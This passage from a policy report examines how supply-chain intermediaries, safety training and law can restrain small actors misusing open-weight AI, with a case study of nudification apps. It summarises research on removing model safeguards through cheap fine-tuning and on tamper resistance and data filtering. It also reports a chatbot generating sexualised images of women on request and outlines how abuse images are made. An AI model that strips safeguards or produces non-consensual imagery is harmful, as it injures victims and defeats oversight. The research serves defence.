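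Business customers would make the ban more effective. A hospital with lawyers and an insurer is unlikely to buy an app that runs on an unapproved model, even if it thinks it wouldn't be caught. The ban would therefore work best against harms that depend on selling a service to many people, and against misuse of models too large to run without a host. It would do least against a lone user with a small model, such as a fraudster working from home, who has no lawyers or insurer to satisfy.

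The cost to lawful developers depends on what needs approval. If every fine-tuned version needed separate approval, the fees would burden small firms most, and many harmless products would disappear. A government could reduce this burden by approving base models and requiring only a cheap automated test for each modified version.

The points along the supply chain differ most in how easily a small actor can get round them:

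| Point of control | How few providers? | How hard to replace? | Can they see violations? | Do they have a reason to act? | Lawful activity at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developers, before release | Perhaps a dozen leading ones | Hard only if nearly all of them refuse | They can test for dangerous abilities, but can't see later use | Weak, because publishing attracts users and investors | Very high |
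| Chip makers | Very few | Hard for training, unnecessary for small models | No | Mainly government orders | High |
| Cloud providers | Many, with a few giants | Easy for fine-tuning, hard for training | Large training runs only | Little without a law | Low for identity checks, high for inspecting data |
| Model hubs | One main hub and a few others | Easy for small files, harder for very large ones | Yes, while uploaders label their models | Some, to protect their reputation | Moderate |
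| Redistributors | Three make half of the copies, but over 1,000 others exist | Very easy | Yes | Very little | Moderate, higher if whole accounts close |
| Companies that host models | Many | Easy for small models, hard for the largest | Yes, if they test what they host | Strong if the law penalizes them | Depends on the cost of approval |

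## What does the trade in nudification apps show?

Nudification means using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a nude or sexual image without that person's consent. Most of the victims are women and girls. Many small sellers offer it, often using open-weight image models that they didn't train. App stores, advertising platforms and a growing number of governments forbid it. If nobody can enforce this rule on small actors, rules that people disagree about will probably be even harder to enforce.

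### How people make and sell the images

Some people make the images at home. An image model often can't depict a particular person well, so users add a small file fine-tuned on photographs of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image-generation models. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times by the end of 2024, and most of the models were add-on files of this kind. Making such a file took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home graphics card. In a separate sample of 2,083 models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

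Not all of these models were meant for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models as "sexy" and only 0.2% as "nude", although the hub's ban on sexual images of real people gave them a reason to avoid such tags. Few uploaders did it for money, since the models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, an average of four cents each. Freezing payment accounts would therefore hardly have affected most uploaders.

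Newer methods need only one photograph. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. They identified 24,105 such images and videos in 41 days in early 2026. The Stable Diffusion family produced 42% of the fully generated images, and one other open-weight model produced two-thirds of the videos.

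About 56% of this material targeted people who weren't celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues conclude that users increasingly target people they know. That is plausible because the tools have become easier to use. But the earlier research included a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, so the comparison probably exaggerates the change.

Most customers use a commercial service instead. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), identified 181 websites where a visitor can upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexual image. The sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month. Some were general face-swapping or photo-editing tools without effective safeguards. ISD also found at least 36 automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram that produce such images.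 Services typically give away a few images, then charge $1 or less for each one.

There are fewer operators than websites. ISD examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that each seemed to share an operator, because the addresses in each group used the same browser icon. Running several sites lets an operator appeal to different customers and stay in business if one address disappears. One of the busiest sites belongs to a business registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service apply Estonian law.

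Estimates of the sellers' income are rough. In 2025 Lakatos reviewed 85 nudification websites for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and WIRED reported the resulting income estimate as up to $36 million a year. One site in ISD's study claims to have paid $2.6 million to people who brought it customers, at a commission of up to 40%. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million.

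### When hubs delete the models

Hawkins and colleagues noticed that Civitai originally banned sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the pictures advertising a model weren't explicit. Civitai enforced its rules on children more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child abuse images, and the researchers found no models for making realistic images of minors.

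In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models that depict real people. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the largest model hub. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so most of the models may not have reached Hugging Face, though some of the rest survived elsewhere.

Cui and colleagues collected 1,451 working links to sexual models that 4chan users had shared directly or through guides, and 98.7% of these links led to a single archive of models removed from other hubs. Almost all the models shared through the archive were first posted on Civitai or Hugging Face, and 63% had been deleted from the original hub at least once. The researchers withhold the archive's name and conclude that hubs should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

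The 63% figure doesn't measure the share of deleted models that survive. If a hub deletes 10,000 models and 1,000 remain available elsewhere, a researcher who collects working links will find only those 1,000. To measure the effect of deletion, someone would have to start with a list of deleted models and check how many of them people could still find and download. The study also shows that this community relies heavily on one archive, which might be a good target for enforcement until someone copies it.

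An older case shows that users move elsewhere after a ban and that losing a single supplier can close a site. When Reddit banned its main sexual deepfake community in 2018, many members moved to a website devoted to the same material, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). That site became the largest of its kind and stayed open until May 2025. Its closing notice said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. Less than a year later the 4chan board was busy, though nobody has measured how many of the site's users moved there.

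### Apps that return to the stores

Apple and Google both prohibit nudification apps, but outsiders keep finding them in the companies' app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The companies removed most of them. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) describes a second investigation in April, in which searches returned 49 apps in Google's store and 46 in Apple's. About 40% of these could show women nude or scantily clad. The stores also ran advertisements for such apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them.

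By June, search terms that ISD had used to find nudification apps in March no longer returned any. Yet in July San Francisco's city attorney ordered Apple to remove eight more apps from its store and Google to remove five more, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026).

In October the watchdog searched again, this time with accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that the accounts had access to 135 apps that could undress people or put them in sexual videos. Both stores had blocked the most obvious search words, but more general searches still returned such apps. Parental controls didn't prevent the downloads, because the stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

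The counts from January, April and October don't show a trend, since the search terms and accounts differed. The stores can act quickly once somebody else finds the apps. Three days after the watchdog asked Apple for comment in October, the company tightened its rules, and Google suspended apps and restricted more search terms. But apps that the stores removed kept working on the test phones.

The 135 apps had earned $3.9 billion worldwide, including everything people bought in general-purpose apps. Apple and Google receive only a commission, so their revenue from nudification must be much smaller, though *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) presents the whole sum as theirs. Any commission still gives them a reason to look less hard for nudification apps.

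Some sellers also hide the forbidden function from reviewers. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and web addresses that posed as everyday tools, such as language lessons. Once installed, each app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed a harmless version or a sexual one. People who came through a particular Facebook or Instagram advertisement seemed to get the sexual version, while a reviewer who opened the app directly could see only the harmless one. Apple removed 19 of the apps. A store could catch more by testing apps the way customers reach them and by testing again after approval.

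### Advertisements, search and lawsuits

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 for repeatedly advertising nudification apps. The advertising continued. Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudification tools on Meta's platforms that autumn, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. Without comparable monthly counts, nobody can tell whether the lawsuit reduced the advertising.

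Blocking every advertisement would still leave most of the traffic. ISD traced 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026:

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

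Advertisements matter more than their 2.7% share of visitors suggests, because someone who discovers a site through one may later return directly. The same is true of search engines, which sent about nine times as many visitors. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to nudification tools on the first page of results. Six popular chatbots refused when ISD asked them for a list of such tools, so a company that helps people find information can decline to help them find these tools.

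Lawsuits against the sellers have closed some sites. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 popular ones in August 2024. By June 2025, ten were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. But customers still had plenty of other sites to choose from. Visits to ten leading sites that Indicator follows rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025.

### Payments and hosting

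ISD found references to Square on 39 of the 181 nudification sites, to Stripe on at least 25 and to PayPal on 20, but didn't check whether the sites could take payments through them. On several of the sites it examined closely, what looked like a card payment went through a cryptocurrency service, so the card company might not know what the customer was buying. Some sites accept Telegram's currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site recruits people to use their personal payment accounts to collect money from customers.

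Sellers would hardly choose such awkward arrangements if they could easily get ordinary card accounts, so payment companies' refusals have probably hurt their business somewhat. However, there seems to be no before-and-after study of nudification sellers like the one of illegal pharmacies. The best evidence that payment pressure can work in AI is Civitai's ban, but Civitai was an established company with a lawful business to protect.

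The websites also rely on a few large technical companies. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, served 104 of ISD's 181 sites, and the hosting company Vercel served another 28, bringing the total to nearly three-quarters. ISD stresses that it has no evidence that these companies know what the sites do. In the earlier review by Lakatos, Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

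If Cloudflare dropped all its nudification customers on the same day, many sites would go offline or slow down. ISD expects operators to move quickly to another provider, because they use standard software that they can set up again there. It thinks lasting disruption would take coordinated action by several companies. The closure of the large deepfake site in 2025 suggests some operators are less prepared to move.

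### Laws against images and laws against tools

The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This can help a victim whose images are spreading, but the act doesn't ban the tools that make them, and a site that delivers an image privately to one customer may have nothing to take down.

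Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that several criminalise the creation of these images without clearly defining who counts as the creator. It could be the customer who uploads the photograph, the firm that runs the app, or the developer of the model. Small app developers may therefore not know whether these laws apply to them, and prosecutors may not know either.

Britain has gone further. Since February 2026 it has been a crime there to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to make one. The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April, also criminalises supplying nudification tools. ISD found 163 of its 181 sites accessible from Britain on 1 April, and repeating that count would show whether sellers have withdrawn. It is discouraging that only two of the 163 checked visitors' ages, as sites with pornographic content have had to do since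 July 2025.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system in the EU to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Makers of general image tools must also build in safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. On the day it took effect, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta to explain what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading.

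*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They still relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and at least two appeared to send customers' photographs to an open-weight model from Alibaba. One day is far too soon to judge the law, but the test gives a useful baseline for later ones.

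Consent makes the ban difficult to check. Many of the sites ask customers to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has agreed. Mantzarlis didn't want to use a real person's photograph without consent, so he tested ten sites with a realistic picture of someone who doesn't exist. None rejected it, and six produced a nude image for free. But a seller could argue that undressing an imaginary person is legal and that its safeguards would have stopped a real case. Mantzarlis suggests letting inspectors test with photographs that real people donate for the purpose, or giving regulators full access to how the sites process images.

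### Has the trade shrunk?

The available counts of visitors can't answer this. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, made an early one in 2023, and others followed:

| Period | Sites counted | Monthly traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors | Graphika, cited by ISD |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | Over 10 million visits | Indicator |
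| December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten busiest of 181 | About 54 million visits | ISD |
| October 2026 | The ten most visited | Over 38 million visits | Mantzarlis |

The last three rows each cover ten sites, but not necessarily the same ten. ISD also counted general tools that Indicator may have left out. So it isn't safe to conclude that traffic nearly quadrupled between October 2025 and October 2026, or that it fell by 30% between the last two rows. Only Indicator's comparison, which shows the 4% rise, clearly follows the same sites, and even that misses customers who moved to newer sites.

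Falling prices are weak evidence that enforcement has not made the trade much riskier. When it does, sellers usually need to charge more to make up for lost accounts and equipment. ISD found that prices had fallen significantly as the tools multiplied, and Cui and colleagues cite services that charge as little as six cents an image. Cheaper computing could also explain the fall, but enforcement has evidently not raised sellers' costs enough to offset those savings.

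Figures on victims are even less reliable. In a Save the Children survey that Lakatos cites, one in five young people in Spain said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were under 18. Repeating such a survey before and after a ban would measure the most important outcome, the change in the number of victims, but the published figures come from one-off surveys that asked different questions. Surveys also miss the many victims who never learn that an image exists.

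The clearest fall followed a change by one large company. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot to undress women in photographs, and the chatbot produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI, which develops the chatbot, restricted the function to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards on 14 January. ISD found more than 428,000 posts asking for changes to women's clothing or appearance between November and the end of March, most of them from late December to 11 January. It found about 33,000 such posts in February and 15,000 in March, and the chatbot appeared to have stopped complying. The safeguards may not explain the whole fall, because media attention was also fading and some users may have gone elsewhere. Still, xAI could change its hosted model for everyone at once, and nobody can do that for 181 websites.

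### Were the chokepoints weak or hardly used?

Each explanation fits part of the trade. The chokepoints are weak against people who make images at home. These users already have the models, can get more from an archive, and don't need a bank, an app store or a web host. Cui and colleagues note that a popular image model runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Deleting models and closing forums may inconvenience these users, but intermediaries can deny them little else.

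For commercial sellers, the better explanation is that intermediaries hardly used their power. Nearly three-quarters of the sites relied on one of two technical companies. Search engines listed the tools openly, and the app stores removed apps mainly after a watchdog or a journalist found them. The sellers are also easy to detect, because most have to tell customers what they offer.

Sellers of nudification apps adapted whenever someone acted against them. They disguised their apps, took cryptocurrency and replaced deleted Telegram accounts. But each action against them was isolated, and a seller who loses one service can use the others while replacing it. Spam sellers also coped with occasional complaints, but not with persistent complaints about pirated software. Nobody has yet put that kind of pressure on nudification sellers, so their survival is weak evidence that they could withstand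 it.

An experiment could settle much of this. Search engines, hosts and payment companies could refuse service to all known nudification sites in a few randomly chosen countries for several months, while researchers recorded visits to old and new sites. Surveys could show whether fewer teenagers were using the tools. Customers could get around the restrictions with software that hides their location, but the results would show how many did so.

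### Which other harms are similar?

Like nudification sites, fraud services need customers and often advertise what they do. Intermediaries could find many of them by searching as a customer would. Because some apps are disguised, intermediaries would also have to keep testing them after the first approval.

A developer who skips safety tests is harder to find than a nudification site, because developers don't advertise that they skipped tests. If that developer makes a medical-notes app, cutting it off would also deprive clinics of a useful product. Dedicated nudification sites have very little lawful use, so intermediaries can refuse to serve them and do little harm, but they have to be more careful with general photo editors.

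People who try nudification sites also differ from someone planning a biological attack. Many have no technical skill, and some are schoolchildren acting on impulse. Making the tools harder to find and pay for could put off many of them, but it would hardly stop an attacker, who would need only one surviving copy from an archive like the one 4chan users rely on.

The most capable open-weight language models may be easier to control in one respect, because most small actors can't run them at home the way they can run the image models used for nudification.

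## Can safeguards survive modification by small actors?

Regulators would have much less reason to watch thousands of small actors if upstream developers could build lasting safeguards into their base models. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without safeguards, which shows that the usual ones don't last. The two main remedies researchers have tried are training a model to resist tampering and keeping dangerous knowledge out of it from the start.

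### Why refusal training does not last

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but removes little of what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around existing abilities. Further fine-tuning can undo it with very little data, because the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

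In 2023, researchers used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of two well-known models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the work, reports that ten harmful examples were enough to make both models answer most harmful requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cost less than $0.20. The models would also help with bombs and malware, although the researchers hadn't trained them on either task.

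The same researchers also fine-tuned the models on popular, harmless datasets, which weakened the safeguards too, though not as much. The firm that makes the medical-notes app might not notice this, because it would check whether the app writes good notes, not whether the app still refuses to write malware.

Newer models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. It scored their answers to dangerous requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). It counted only tampered versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that complies but has lost its abilities is little use to a criminal. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. A smaller set of tests on models with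 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

For one version of Llama 3, the average score was 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the damage a typical small firm would do, because the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result.

### Training models to resist tampering

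Some developers simulate attacks while training a model and adjust its weights until the attacks achieve less. Others use circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests so that it can't produce a useful answer.

Inventors of methods for making safeguards resist tampering often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of rounds of hostile fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the best methods withstood only several hundred rounds when other researchers tested them. Inventors can honestly overestimate their safeguards because they usually train a model against a narrow range of attacks, and a safeguard that stops those may fail against others.

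Hossain and colleagues tested this on five protected models published by other researchers and 21 they made themselves using seven protection methods. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. A method called TAR did slightly better than most. The published TAR model's worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but its accuracy on the general knowledge test was only 18%, compared with about 45% without TAR. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. When the researchers applied TAR themselves, it slightly reduced one model's average harm score and had no effect on two others.

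A company that wants people to use its model has little reason to accept such a loss for so little protection. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, listed open-weight models from seven large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, that its developer had reported testing against hostile fine-tuning before release.

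### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has nothing to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest version of their filter removed every document that contained two or more terms common in research on dangerous pathogens, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small AI model to decide which of these documents to keep in the last part of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

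The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested the models on questions about topics related to biological weapons, chosen so that the answers were not themselves dangerous. On one version of the test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their other abilities showed no measurable loss.

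Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring back any of the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A small firm that fine-tunes a filtered model for its own purposes is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

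The computing needed to restore a capability removed by data filtering is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not very many, but they expect getting the data to be harder. The 24,453 biology documents they used, together with the test questions, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material should be harder to collect, although nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

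Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A person who can find the right passage could read it without a model, so this gap may matter less than it seems. But many models can now search the web themselves, and it is still unclear how much worse a model without background knowledge would be at finding and combining the relevant information.

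### Stronger filters

Most later experiments use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which let them keep more of the useful text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are much larger than any in these experiments.

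Rathi and Radford found that filtering a subject out of a model's training data with their method made the model better at recognising questions it should refuse. After the same refusal training, a model whose data had been filtered word by word refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. A model trained without whole medical documents did worse and also refused many harmless questions.

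Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used some of the removed documents against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text the model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
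|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, suppression made the attack 20 times longer. But at six operations per parameter per token, 2.09 million tokens take only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly half a minute on a data-centre chip. Even after the longest attack, the largest model remained somewhat worse at medical questions than one that had only been filtered. The token counts aren't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured answers to specialised questions rather than text prediction, but they suggest that the amount of computing required won't by itself stop anyone who has the data.

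Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, reached a similar conclusion about models that predict the properties of proteins. These models are small, and their developers typically publish the weights. The researchers trained models with up to three billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Getting the data is less of a barrier here than it is for weapons expertise, since much of the data on viral proteins is public.

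### Which harms can filtering prevent?

Filtering works best when a harm depends on specialised facts that appear in a small share of the training documents, as in parts of biology and chemistry. Even there, results depend on how developers filter. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering did little for gpt-oss and another in which it failed on a narrow scientific topic. They conclude that filtering out a whole field seems to work better than filtering out a small part of one.

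Filtering out hacking knowledge is much harder, because a programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it, and both learn from the same manuals, bug reports and code. A filter strict enough to prevent a model from attacking software would probably also make it worse at writing secure software. The medical experiments had a smaller version of this problem, as the filtered models lost some ability in biology, the nearest field the researchers wanted to keep. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for hacking as an open question, so it might still work in part, but nobody has yet shown that it can separate attack from defence.

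Other harms require little special knowledge. For example, a model that can write a business letter can write a fraudulent one. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing abusive or otherwise harmful text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but not a general tendency to produce harmful answers, which a model can learn from very little data. Filtering nude pictures out of an image model's training data would probably not stop nudification for long, because users already make add-on files from a few dozen pictures.

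Resistance to tampering would be more useful against fraud and abuse, because it can in principle protect refusals on any subject. But of the approaches, it has failed most clearly in independent tests. No safeguard built into an open-weight model today can replace action against the people who use the model for fraud or abuse.

Filtering could create real obstacles for an amateur trying to make biological weapons, but only until a skilled person published a version of the model with the missing knowledge restored or an upstream developer released an equally capable unfiltered model.

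### What helps careless developers

Safeguards that a determined attacker can remove in an afternoon may still work well for a firm that has no wish to remove them. Such a firm mostly keeps the safeguards that come with the model it downloads, so the upstream developer's defaults matter greatly, and they vary widely. Before any tampering, one Mistral model in *TamperBench* scored 0.64 for harmful answers, higher than the average for Llama 3 after harmless fine-tuning. A small firm could avoid much of this risk by choosing a different base model, if someone published the scores in a form it could understand.

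Upstream developers can also supply a separate filter for requests and answers. Unlike refusal training, a separate filter isn't damaged by fine-tuning the main model. Anyone can delete it, but the UK AI Security Institute considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and useful to downstream developers, who can build them into their products.

The filters themselves need to improve. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested two widely available ones on dangerous biology requests. Google's ShieldGemma caught only 50.9% of them. Meta's Llama Guard caught 84.5%, but it also blocked 11.3% of harmless requests. A small biotechnology firm would soon switch the filter off if it blocked one in nine ordinary questions. BioSafe-Guard, a filter designed for biology, did better in a separate test of 90 attacks, each spread over several messages. It caught nearly 98% of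 them by the third message. But a firm would need other filters for dangers outside biology.

Tamper-resistant training may protect better against careless fine-tuning than against deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and training was short. This is closer to what might happen to a firm that fine-tunes a model on customer messages without checking them all. With carefully chosen settings, one method cut the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

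A firm can check whether fine-tuning has weakened its model's safeguards by running a safety test before and after. Hossain and colleagues have published free software that does this for any model on Hugging Face or on the firm's own computer. At the $0.0003 per reply estimated earlier for a model with 70 billion parameters, 1,000 test replies would cost 30 cents, and a few dollars would probably cover the actual computing cost. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any material change, such as new training data or new tools that the model can use. Refusal tests don't show whether the model has gained a dangerous new ability, which is much harder and more expensive to measure.

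Researchers have developed methods that protect safeguards during fine-tuning, for example by mixing in examples of safe answers, and others that restore them afterwards if a firm finds damage. Hossain and colleagues left both kinds out of their comparison because an upstream developer can't make anyone use them. But a well-meaning small firm controls its own fine-tuning and can choose to use them.

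## What does the law ask of small developers, and do they comply?

Most new AI safety laws cover the companies that train the largest models, so a small firm that modifies an open-weight model has few duties under them. It is more likely to fall under rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, or under older laws on advertising and privacy. Researchers have measured compliance with only a few of these rules and found little compliance that an outsider could confirm.

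### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models.

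The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission assumes such an effect if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. An annex to the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025) gives two ways to estimate computation, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

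By the architecture method, the medical-notes firm's base model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. The firm's fine-tuning run took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, roughly 170,000 times less than the threshold. To become a provider, the firm would have to train on its notes 500,000 times and spend about $4.4 million on rented chips.

Upstream developers often don't say how much computation they used. If a modifier can't estimate the figure either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The medical-notes firm's computation would still be about 2,600 times below the lower threshold. Even for the smallest models that normally count as general-purpose, reaching the threshold would cost around $70,000 at the same rental price. A medium-sized company might spend that much, but few hobbyists would.

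A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had indicated that it expected the rules to cover very few downstream developers. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger. Fine-tuning that cost less than $0.20 undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal training. Removing safeguards arguably changes a model's systemic risk, but the person who does it stays far below the compute threshold. A redistributor who only compresses models does no training at all.

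### What EU law requires of a small firm's app

The AI Act also regulates finished products, which it calls AI systems, and these rules don't depend on how much training a firm has done. Users of a new chatbot must be told they are talking to a machine. Tools that generate text, images or sound must mark their output in a form that software can read, and tools already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start. The Act's bans, which now cover nudification, apply to firms of every size.

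The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. An app that only writes up a doctor's notes may not be high-risk, but one that also suggests a diagnosis probably is.

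Small firms can use simpler documentation for high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends this relief to small mid-caps, which the Council of the European Union describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. They also get more flexibility in how they monitor a product after release. Small firms, start-ups and small mid-caps will have priority in a new EU "sandbox", where developers can try out a system under a regulator's supervision.

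Smaller firms also face lower fines. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover for a large company, and the lower of the two for a small or medium-sized one. A firm with a turnover of €500,000 therefore risks at most €35,000. In the deterrence model, if that firm cares only about money, it will ignore a rule that costs more than €35,000 to follow, even if it is certain to be caught. An order to withdraw the product would probably worry such a firm more than the fine.

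### American thresholds and the open-source lobby

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. An Illinois law that starts at the same time also targets large developers of leading models and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

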